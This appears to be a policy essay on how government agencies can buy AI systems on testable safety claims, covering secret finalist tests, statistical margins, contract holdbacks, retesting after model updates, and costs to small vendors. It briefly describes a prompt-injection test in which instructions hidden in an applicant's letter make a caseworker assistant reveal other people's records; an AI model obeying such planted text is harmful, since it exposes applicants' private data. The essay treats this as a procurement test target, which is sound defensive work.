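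A company's leadership in safety doesn't show that the particular product an agency is buying is safe. A developer could publish excellent research on controlling future models and still sell the agency an assistant that leaks applicants' records. Officials should therefore give preference in a tender only for evidence about the system on offer.

Arbel compares the charter to Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that used federal purchasing to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. Under Pfizer's first large contract, the government would pay for doses only after regulators had authorised the vaccine, which required a clinical trial. The charter lacks such a test because no regulator runs a comparable trial for AI safety, so the government would have to decide what counted as success before it could guarantee a purchase.

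Simpler compliance is the least suitable benefit because it could reduce scrutiny of a developer just when the developer has more to gain from abusing its status. Access to datasets is easier to defend because the government can give researchers data for a specific project and check how they use it.

Political favouritism is another risk. Arbel cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that federal purchasing matters even to leading developers. In early 2026, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Officials with broad discretion to judge "leadership" could likewise favour developers that accept their terms over more careful ones. Published criteria and test results would make this harder to hide.

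A narrower charter could work. The government could publish a few tests for each type of product, choose an examiner to run them, and give priority only to the version that passed. This would be less ambitious than a charter for leaders, but a losing bidder could see why it lost.

### How to buy on safety claims

The buyer should first turn each safety criterion into a claim that someone can test. For the caseworkers' assistant, one such claim is that instructions hidden in an applicant's letter make the assistant reveal another person's records in fewer than 1 percent of attempts. The tender should specify the attacks, the number of attempts and the settings, following the reporting standards for dangerous-capability tests where they apply. The buyer shouldn't award points for claims it can't write a test for, such as "the vendor puts safety first".

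Before choosing a winner, the agency should test the AI systems offered in the two or three best bids, using its own secret questions and the exact version each vendor will supply. If each test costs $50,000, testing three finalists costs $150,000, less than 1 percent of a $20 million contract. An agency without specialists could share an examiner with other agencies, as long as the vendors don't choose or pay the examiner.

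The scoring should allow for chance. Suppose an agency runs 200 attacks against each of two finalists, and 8 succeed against one and 12 against the other. The difference is 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points, so it may be luck. The agency should give both vendors the same score or run more tests. Otherwise, a difference that might disappear in a retest could decide the award.

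The agency should write the winning vendor's safety claims into the contract. In the earlier tender, bidder B's false statement cost the agency $2 million. The agency could withhold that sum for a year and release it if the system passed again, which is easier than recovering it later. The contract should also give an outside examiner access to the full test records and let the agency cancel if a claim proves false. A federal vendor that lied could owe much more under the False Claims Act.

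MORSECORP's 11-month delay suggests that contracts should also require vendors to report any outside test result worse than the one in their bid, perhaps within 30 days. Vendors that report promptly should get time to fix the problem without a penalty, because otherwise they may stop commissioning tests.

Losing bidders can also help check the winner's safety claims, because they know the technology and have a financial reason to expose false ones. In 2008, complaints from competitors led to an agreement over how LG tested some of its refrigerators. A buyer could publish the winner's claims and investigate any challenge that included a repeatable test. It shouldn't rely on rivals alone, as Energy Star largely did, because rivals may lack access or want to avoid scrutiny of their own products.

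Finally, the agency needs to retest after updates. A CMMC self-assessment lasts for three years, but a developer may replace its model several times in a single year. The contract should name the model version and require the vendor to give notice before changing it, early enough for the agency to rerun the tests. If the new version fails, the agency should be able to keep the old one for a while. Urgent security repairs can't wait for retesting, so the vendor should install them at once and let the agency test afterwards.

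The agency should also retest when an update gives the model new tools or removes a filter, even if the model itself is unchanged. An assistant that can send emails can do more damage than one that only drafts them.

### Small vendors and the number of bidders

Fixed costs burden small vendors most. Suppose a company pays $200,000 for a certificate that lasts three years and wins one contract in that time. The certificate costs 40 percent of the revenue from a $500,000 contract, but 1 percent of the revenue from a $20 million one. The small vendor also has to pay before it knows whether it will win a contract. GAO estimates that small businesses make up roughly three-quarters of the Pentagon's contractors, so a costly entry requirement can exclude much of a market.

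Fewer bidders usually means higher prices. Suppose bidders' costs are spread evenly between $16 million and $22 million, and the lowest-cost bidder wins at a price just below the second-lowest cost. With five bidders, the expected price is $18 million. If a certificate requirement excludes three of them at random, the expected price rises to $20 million, and the requirement is worthwhile only if the agency values the certificate at more than $2 million. However, some of the excluded vendors may have been cheap because they neglected safety, in which case part of the higher price pays for work the agency wanted.

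For the most advanced models, an entry requirement could leave just one bidder, which could then set almost any price. The buyer should therefore ask potential vendors beforehand whether they could meet it. It should reserve entry requirements for systems that could do serious damage, such as an agent that can change tax records. For other systems it should use points or a price advantage, except where the risk is minimal, as with a chatbot that gives a park's opening hours.

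Dropping outside checks also hurts honest small vendors. A company that spends $200,000 on security has to charge more than a rival that spends nothing and reports a score of 104. The head of the five-person company that received the $200,000 quote told Congress that the answer was "not to lower the bar". He asked the Pentagon to focus on the information that mattered and help small companies protect it.

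He and another witness proposed secure online workspaces that several suppliers could share, so that they would not each have to build their own. AI buyers could similarly provide a shared testing service and charge small vendors nothing until they win a contract. They could also test each underlying model once and let every vendor that uses it rely on the result. A small vendor would then need to show only that its own instructions, tools and data had not weakened the model's safeguards, and the buyer would still have to test that.
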